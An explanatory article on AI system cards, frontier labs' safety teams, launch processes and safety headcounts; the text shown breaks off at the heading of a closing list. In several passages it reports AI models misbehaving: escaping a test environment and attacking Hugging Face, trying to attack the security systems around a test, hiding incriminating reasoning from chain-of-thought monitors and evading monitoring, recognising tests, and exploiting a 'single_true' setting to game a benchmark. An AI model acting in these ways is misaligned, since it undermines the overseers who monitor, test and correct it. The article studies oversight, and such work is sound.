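# Safety teams and system cards at frontier AI companies

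## What is a system card, and where did it come from?

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes when it releases a model. It describes the model, the measures meant to keep it from causing harm, and the safety tests done on both. System cards matter most for frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each of these companies employs safety staff, whose main job is to study or reduce harm from its models. The card is the fullest account most outsiders will get of what those staff found before a release.

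### From training to release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 describes the two stages in which developers usually train a language model. First they train the model on a large body of internet text to predict the next word. Then they train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it produces answers people prefer. In this second stage they also teach it to refuse some requests, such as direct requests for illicit advice.

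Testing overlaps with the later stages of training. In August 2022, OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training and began recruiting outside experts to probe the model. Rounds of testing and fixes followed. OpenAI ran an internal round of attacks on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released the model that month.

Much of this work is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. More than 50 experts took part for GPT-4, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably affected what they looked for. Programs now do some of the red teaming. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-Red, a program that writes prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

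Refusals make it harder to test what a model is capable of. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it declines, the tester doesn't learn what it knows. Companies therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. It answers as well as it can, so testers can see what the model could do if safeguards failed. OpenAI had a similar version of GPT-4, called "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safety measures, and often described GPT-4's risks by reference to it.

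Even a model that is not underperforming on purpose can score below its real ability. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. For example, a model asked to break into a practice computer network will fail if it cannot run code, but the same model may succeed with a terminal and twenty attempts. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence of safety. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments on elicitation in seven.

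Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. A model that recognises a staged opportunity to misbehave may behave well in the test but still misbehave when the opportunity is real. OpenAI named this among the limits of its alignment tests on Astra, which check whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do.

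The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI, because with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm, such as refusal training, a filter that blocks an answer, or a ban on an abusive account. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include a monitor that alerts staff, who can then stop the model's work.

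Companies give some tests to external assessors, outside organisations that test a model or review the company's evidence. For GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center made a preliminary check of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

A system card normally appears on the day the model is released. In *Path to Astra*, a notice published before the release, OpenAI promised details of its tests in a system card "at launch", and it published the card and model together on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had already been using Astra internally, under restrictions, so a card published on release day may still come well after a model's first use. Sometimes the card comes after the release. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A week earlier, a spokesperson had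 said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

A system card can also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later, in places because figures were labelled with the wrong model's name. For larger changes, a company may issue an addendum, a later document that updates or extends an existing card instead of replacing it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists an addendum to the Astra card for a model named GPT-6.1 Terra. It therefore helps to give the version's date when quoting a card.

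### From model cards to system cards

The system card developed from a much shorter document called the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019. Their template had nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats.

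Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards because they were concerned that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the products were in use. The researchers therefore wanted the cards to report results by group, such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of groups. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They also said from the start that a card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

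A page or two is enough to document a smile detector, which does only one thing, but people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, including help with a weapon. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer reporting format, points out that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

The word "system" in the name came from Meta. On 23 February 2022 it published a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). Meta argued that a model rarely works alone. The same image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and help recommend posts in another, and a reader would learn little about either product from a card for the classifier. Procope, Cheema and colleagues set out the design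 in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*: a diagram of the whole product, links to the model cards of its parts, information on human reviewers and other parts that are not AI, and a worked example that follows one input through the system. They also foresaw two difficulties that remain today: systems change faster than people can update the documents, and too much detail can help an attacker. By June 2023 Meta was sharing 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram, written largely for ordinary users (Meta, 2023).

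OpenAI's GPT-4 card adopted the name but focused on danger. It listed twelve areas of risk, from false statements and privacy to weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". In a footnote, OpenAI credited both earlier forms and explained that it often analysed the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the card's length as 60 pages.

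Documentation moved from the model to the whole system because the parts around a model affect what it can do and how dangerous it is. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. A filter can stop an answer the model would have given, a tool such as a web browser lets the model act where it could otherwise only advise, and account rules determine who can use it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that its two current models are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A document about the underlying model alone would not show these differences.

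A system card may include tests of both the bare model and the finished product, so readers have to check which one a score applies to. OpenAI ran its tests of Astra against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) without the filters it uses in production, and said that these tests measured only one layer of protection. For some conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested the model with a system-level safeguard switched on.

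By 2026 the record of one or two pages had grown to book length. Anthropic's June card was 319 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The table of contents in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists sections past page 90.

### Four documents that readers confuse

A developer writes its system card for a particular release. The question is what the tests on this model and its safeguards showed.

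The safety framework comes before the system card and covers models that do not yet exist. It is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. Developers revise their frameworks from time to time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, for example, lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The company sets thresholds in the framework and reports in the system card whether the model has reached them.

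In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models still pose with all safeguards counted, and whether that risk is acceptable. The report often covers several models at once, and its argument relies on assumptions as well as test scores. Anthropic issued one in August 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, refers to it. The boundary between risk reports and system cards is not strict. For example, Google DeepMind's Argon report includes an assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, with a list of key assumptions.

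Researchers inside or outside a company can publish a research paper at any time, to explain how a method works or what an experiment found. The difference between a research paper and a system card was hard to see with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered capabilities and limitations, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method and data construction, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also included the system card in the same file, which the LessWrong post called confusing.

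### What each developer calls them

Companies use their own names for the framework and for the report that comes with a model. The framework names below follow METR's list.

| Developer | Safety framework | Report on a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | System card |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | System card |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Model card, with a separate safety report |
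| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Safety & Preparedness Report |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Model card |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Transparency Note |

The entry for Google DeepMind is the most confusing. The company puts the full results of its frontier safety tests in the safety report and a summary in the model card, so comparing its model card with an OpenAI system card means comparing a summary with a full report. Meta's 22 "system cards" are about Facebook and Instagram. Its equivalent of an OpenAI system card is the document it published for its model Muse Spark, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes in its comparison of company reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses the older name, but it opens with the company's commitment to evaluate the model's behaviour and add safeguards, which are the subjects of a system card.

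### Who writes the card

The company that sells the model also writes its system card, chooses most of the tests, and decides which results to publish. OpenAI said in 2023 that the GPT-4 card was not comprehensive and that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns.

Results are also much easier to report than effort. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That figure is useful, but readers can't learn from it how many people designed the attacks, how long they spent, or what they would have tried with another month. Nor can readers learn from a score why a company made the decision that rests on it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that the biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2 had gone up and Anthropic had judged them still below the next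 threshold, but it was unclear what score would have reached it.

Mistakes in the work can be just as hard to see from outside. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because the original runs had a faulty configuration. Until then, readers of the card had only the incorrect scores.

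## What do the safety teams at these companies do?

The results in a system card come from people with different jobs. Some train models, some attack them, and others write rules or follow up on reports of abuse. Companies often rename and reorganize their teams, so it is easier to learn the functions before the team names.

### Alignment research and interpretability

Alignment researchers work to make a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. They study what it does during training, identify bad habits that the training accidentally rewards, and change the data or the grading. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Their work produces training methods and tests of behaviour.

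OpenAI built one such test after an accident in the summer of 2026, when its models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used extremely hard or impossible tasks, and the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to do so in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra would not repeat the accident, but weaker evidence about other misbehaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the Astra card that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

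Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model, looking for patterns that go with particular ideas or behaviours. They can use these patterns to build detectors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

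Companies also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is much easier to understand than the model's internal activity, but a model may learn to leave things out of it. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it also needs ways to check alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

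### Capability tests and red teaming

Capability testers try to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. They write tasks with specialists, measure how well human experts do on them, and choose a score that would be a warning sign. Then they run the model on the tasks and read its attempts. They report the scores and their observations to the people who decide whether to release the model.

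For the Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI tested the model with 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The warning score was 80%. Astra scored 63.33% but refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. With refusals counted this way, Astra was above the warning score on three of four such tests. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level below Critical.

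Reading the attempts matters because a test can have faults that do not appear in the score. In another biology test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that only one was right, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test, partly for this reason.

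Red teamers look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, so their task is less fixed. They write attacks, record which ones work, and pass those to colleagues who retrain the model or add a filter. They also rerun old attacks on new versions of the model. This work produces a growing collection of attacks and an estimate of how hard it is to find another.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks by taking half the attacks in one set of tests from a program it had kept out of the model's training. In another set, the attacker could change its approach over several messages, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of the attempts, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reports that on a separate set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still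 got past the model, so the filters around it matter too.

### Safeguards, rules and investigations

Engineers build the safeguards that sit between the user and the model. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, describes a team that works with researchers, product teams and policy staff to turn safety ideas into working systems. These engineers train filters, build account checks and set up different levels of access. They also look for harmful requests that slip through, and try not to block too many harmless ones. For example, OpenAI set Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It also planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first. OpenAI warned users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

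OpenAI's model policy team decides what the model should refuse, in areas including catastrophic risk, mental health and teen safety, according to the job advertisement *Model Policy Manager*. In another advertisement for this kind of work, OpenAI asks staff to improve the rules by studying red-teaming results and cases where the model refused too much or too little. The best-known product of this work is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Recent rules cover teenagers. OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders.

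After the release, other staff watch how people use the model and how it behaves. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that enforce its usage policies and pass what they learn to the teams working on earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press as possible sources of a case. Staff judge how serious each case is, look for the cause and contain the harm. Their work leads to account bans, fixes and, where the law requires it, reports to the authorities.

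Since Astra's release, monitoring has also covered what the model does on its own initiative. If OpenAI's monitor detects a possible unauthorised action, it can stop the task automatically. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the model continues.

OpenAI has a similar system for models in training. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at once. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

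### How the companies arrange the work

Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups in court in 2026, during the legal dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A news item on the testimony, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, gives this list:

- **Safety systems** works on guardrails and evaluations.
- **Preparedness** deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.
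- **Alignment** helps train models to act in line with human values.
- **Model policy** develops the Model Spec.
- **Investigations** is the work of several other teams.

OpenAI's job advertisements group the teams differently from Kolter's list. They place model policy inside Safety Systems, along with safety engineering and several research teams. One of these research teams, described in *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, studies how people can keep control of increasingly capable models. Another, described in *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, studies effects on society, such as what happens when people treat AI as human. "Safety systems" can therefore mean one of the five groups on the list or a much larger department. The list has no separate entry for interpretability or red teaming, although the advertisements mention red teaming as part of Safety Systems.

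Anthropic's team names match the functions more closely. In 2025 it had research teams for alignment and interpretability, a Frontier Red Team that studied dangerous capabilities, and a Safeguards team that dealt with misuse. At Google DeepMind in 2024, a single team, AGI Safety and Alignment, covered alignment research, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

The companies' safety frameworks also differ in which dangers testers have to cover. METR compared the versions in force in December 2025. Anthropic's covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied more than most on numerical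 test scores. These lists do not show how Meta or xAI divides the work among teams.

### From a test result to a launch decision

At OpenAI, the formal route is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests.
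3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing, or different conditions and stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, can review it, and the board can reverse it.

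OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes someone who tracks risks, safeguards, monitoring plans and decision points from early planning until after launch.

The Safety Advisory Group can advise a delay but cannot impose one. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

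Astra is a good case to follow because OpenAI published notices along the way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and kept testing.

Astra then got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but a model may have seen published flaws during training, which makes the score less impressive. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also gave it a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.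 By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

The process delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, during which OpenAI wrote new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But the rules for this situation were unfinished. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still promising an update. The three notices do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or what it recommended.

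Anthropic uses a similar pair of reports, and OpenAI acknowledged the parallel in a footnote. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one METR compared, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for the policy, decide whether to release a model. Before a release goes ahead, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. A safety official therefore has a formal part in the decision, unlike OpenAI's advisory group.

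Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

Outside the management chain, OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power to delay launches. Peters reported in September 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, that the committee could postpone them over safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee, now part of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can require measures to reduce risk. In METR's comparison, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta include conditions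 for halting both release and development, while xAI's includes conditions only for halting release.

### Who writes the system card?

Many people supply material for a system card, and an editor may then decide how it fits together. In August 2026, OpenAI advertised for such an editor in *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, at a salary of $220,000 to $245,000 plus shares. The editor is responsible for the "narrative" of system cards from the start of the work until publication. The job is in the Trustworthy AI team, which also looks after OpenAI's safety website and public governance documents.

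The editor gathers findings from researchers, evaluators and red teamers, and works with policy experts, lawyers, and marketing and communications staff. OpenAI expects the editor to use AI for drafting, finding precedents and preparing material for reviewers. It also wants the editor to build systems that produce these documents faster and more consistently.

An editor could make the cards much better, because evaluators know their own tests well and may not notice what would confuse a stranger. According to the advertisement, the editor will explain the remaining uncertainties and add evidence where a claim needs it, but will also judge "which details matter" in consultation with staff whose job is to promote the product. OpenAI lists the job under "Marketing" on its careers site, although the text of the advertisement places it in Safety Systems. The label alone does not show that marketing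 staff control the card.

Specialists still contribute to system cards alongside the editor. OpenAI lists this work among the duties in its advertisement for policy staff. The company also keeps a more formal record, the Safety and Security Model Report, for models covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and publishes details of the same assessments in system cards or other reports.

### Separate safety teams, or safety work in every team?

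A company can give safety work to a separate team or spread it among the people who build the models and products. OpenAI moved towards the second arrangement in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes the new vice president's job as covering both.

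The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers.

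There are good reasons to spread the work across teams. Much of alignment happens during training, which people outside the training teams may find hard to change. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the text used in early training to the grading used later. A team that saw only the finished model could not have made those changes. A cybersecurity specialist who works with the engineers every day may also notice a new ability before formal testing reveals it. Sharing the work also makes it harder for product teams to treat safety as somebody else's job.

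The advantage of a separate team is that someone is responsible for assessing the overall risk. Constantin's main criticism of the new arrangement is that no single team now has this responsibility. Dangers can overlap, and three subject leads may each reasonably judge their own area acceptable without anyone adding up the risks. OpenAI responds that all three leads report to one person, which helps if that person has the time and authority to compare their findings.

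Independence from the launch schedule is harder to keep when safety work is spread across teams. An engineer whose team has promised a product by Friday has a reason to read an unclear result favourably. The same pressure can reach a separate safety team through the executive it reports to, so making the team separate is not enough. The best arrangement is probably for alignment researchers and safeguard engineers to work alongside the people who build the model, while the people who judge the evidence answer to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. By that standard, putting research and safety under one executive at OpenAI makes the board committee more important, because it is the company's main check that does not report to management.

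## How many people work on safety, and what do the counts mean?

Judging by the published counts, a few hundred people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, which is a small share of their staff. The exact share is hard to estimate because the counts cover different jobs and the companies are growing very fast.

### The published counts

The widest count comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote on 18 March that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the staffing estimate behind this "rough". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Dividing 373 by 11,000 gives 3.4%.

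According to the summary, Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety job. The summary also lists about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If the 373 includes both figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. The 3.4% average therefore does not show the very large difference between OpenAI and xAI.

The OpenAI figure has better support than the others. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, a board member, testified in court that about 200 people work on safety there. He also named the company's safety groups, so we know roughly what the number covers. But it is a round number, and it came from a director of a company with a stake in the case, so it may be too high.

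A public tally of the whole AI safety field, compiled in September 2025, has much lower numbers. It lists 40 people doing technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It also lists 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doing non-technical work such as governance. The total for the three companies is 105, while Olson counted about 370 six months later. The companies are unlikely to have more than tripled their safety staff in that time, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two counts define safety work.

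| Company | Safety staff | Date | Source | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | About 373 | March 2026 | Olson, as reported by Mentat | Full-time safety staff, not defined |
| OpenAI | About 200 | 2026 | Kolter's testimony | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 2026 | Mentat | Safety team, not defined |
| Anthropic | 40 | September 2025 | Field tally | Full-time technical safety research |
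| Google DeepMind | 30 | September 2025 | Field tally | Full-time technical safety research |
| OpenAI | 15 | September 2025 | Field tally | Full-time technical safety research |

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Citing this filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The article has no figure for safety staff.

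### How the share changes with the definition

OpenAI is the easiest company to work through because it has counts under two definitions. We need its total headcount to turn them into shares of its workforce. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to an earlier Olson column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Olson put OpenAI's workforce at double that, about 4,000.

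| Who counts as safety staff at OpenAI | People | Share of 4,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, including alignment | 15 | 0.4% |
| The above, plus evaluations, safeguards, policy and investigations | About 200 | 5% |
| The above, plus security and content enforcement | 300 to 600 (assumed) | 7.5% to 15% |

The last row is only an illustration, which assumes that security and content enforcement employ another 100 to 400 people. Kolter's 200 may already include some enforcement staff, since that figure covers investigations.

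The count in the first row is probably too low. The compiler of the tally estimated company numbers from published research and research agendas, and readers were surprised at how small the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. But even if OpenAI had four times as many technical safety researchers as the tally estimates, they would be only 1.5% of its staff. Without making up any numbers, a critic of OpenAI can say that well under 2% of its employees work on safety, and a defender can say 10%.

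The middle definition is the most useful for judging the work behind a system card, because it includes the people who run the tests and build the safeguards that the card describes. A count of alignment researchers alone leaves out people whose work is plainly about catastrophic harm. For example, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was advertising for analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The case for including all security staff is weaker. Some of them protect the models from theft, which matters a great deal for safety, but others do work that any large software company needs.

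The share of employees who work on safety can also change when the number of safety staff stays the same. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's column. If it reached that size and still had 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Anthropic has grown even faster. If all 170 of the remaining people in Olson's count worked there, which is the most the figures allow, they would have been 8.5% of its staff in February and 3.2% in September.

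Much of this growth is in sales. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the companies' job openings in early March. Sales and related roles made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%.

Olson compared safety roles with the money that goes into making AI more powerful, but the 3.4% is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. It would be fairer to compare safety staff with the people who build the models. Safety staff would be a larger share of that group, though probably still a small one.

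Safety shares are also hard to compare between companies. Denain and Hutcheson point out that Google's sales organisation handles distribution for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople, which makes their safety shares look smaller. But Olson put Google's total staff at 183,000, and some of them probably do security or enforcement work for Gemini that a count of Google DeepMind would miss.

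### How people arrive at a count

The companies' own statements could be the best source, since only the companies have the staff records, but each company chooses whom to count as safety staff. Anthropic lists the responsible development of advanced AI as its public purpose in its filing, and a company with that purpose could describe almost any employee as working on safety. A statement is much more useful when it names the teams, as Kolter's did.

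Outsiders often start by searching professional networks such as LinkedIn for people at a company whose job titles mention safety or alignment. This misses people who work on safety under a general title such as "member of technical staff", and it includes people who have left the company without updating their profiles. The results also give little indication of what each person contributes.

Another method is to count the people named on a company's safety papers. The count includes the company's safety researchers, but also students, outside collaborators and colleagues who helped once. It misses most of the people who build filters or investigate abuse, because they rarely publish. A company that became more secretive and published less would also appear to have lost safety staff.

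Job advertisements are public and easy to count, but they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. The numbers can also be small. OpenAI's 21 openings for its chip project were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. At 7%, research would account for about 50 of them, and safety research for only some of those.

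Counting safety jobs by the categories on a careers page can also mislead. OpenAI lists its system card editor under "Marketing", so such a count would miss that job.

The 2025 field tally combined several of these methods. Its compiler searched for organisations using an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The totals were about 600 in technical safety work and 500 in other work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

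Readers raised good objections to these totals. One was that the tally counts people at safety organisations rather than people who work on safety. It leaves out many academics and others whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations, and it counts too many people at institutes that also do other work. A staff member at one institute, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

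The tally's most important weakness for frontier developers, which its compiler acknowledged, is that many employees may work on safety some of the time. The tally is therefore better evidence that the field has grown than of how many people work on safety at any one company.

### Is headcount a good measure?

Counting only full-time safety staff can miss a lot of work. If 500 engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safeguards, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time employees, but a count like Olson's would include none of them. This matters more when a company spreads safety work across its teams. OpenAI dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were doing some of their research, which a count based on team names would miss.

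AI now does part of the work too. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for employees, worked six times as many hours as the employees did. That figure covers the whole company, so we don't know the ratio in its safety teams. But a safety team of 50 people in 2026 can probably run far more experiments than a team of 50 could in 2023.

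The people who make the models more powerful have the same help from AI agents, so safety teams may not be gaining on them. People also still have to decide whether the agents' work is right. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If an agent runs a thousand safety tests overnight, somebody still has to notice that one was badly designed. Headcount therefore still matters, especially the number of experienced people who can judge evidence.

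Computing power may matter more than either. Alignment researchers need it to train experimental models, and evaluators need it to run long tests many times. According to figures reported by EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 2.8 times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to a total of $637 billion of computing.

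At those rates, 5% of the personnel budget for six months would be about $160 million, while 5% of the computing budget would be about $450 million. Much of the computing serves customers, so the second figure is not purely a research budget. Still, a company could do less for safety by doubling its safety staff than by giving the existing staff more computing power.

Headcounts leave out some spending on safety. For example, the computing OpenAI uses to monitor its models could cost more than the salaries of the people who built the monitoring system.

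### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

The pledge was for a fixed amount, a fifth of OpenAI's computing power as of 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total computing power grew fivefold, that amount would be only 4% of the new total. The pledge also did not specify how much the team would get in its first year.

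Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, citing earlier reporting by the journalist Jeremy Kahn. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after it started.

The public learned about the shortfall from journalists. A headcount would not have revealed it, because the team had researchers but not the computing power it was promised. To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed more than a percentage: they would also have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much the team used each quarter.

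### Figures that would settle the dispute

Each company could end most of this argument by publishing a few figures once a year:

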